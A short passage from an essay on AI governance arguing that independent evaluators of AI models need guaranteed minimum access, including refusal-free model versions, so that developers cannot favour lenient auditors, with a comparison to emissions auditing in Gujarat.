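An evaluator with its own funding would still depend on the developer for access to the model, and the developer could give more access to lenient evaluators. The embedded evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic are in this position, including Transluce, which takes no payment from OpenAI. An auditor in Gujarat, once inside the plant, could measure a chimney's emissions directly. An AI evaluator would need a guaranteed minimum of access to get an equally direct view. That minimum would have to include versions of the model without refusals, and the developer could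 not be allowed to reduce it after an unwelcome report.
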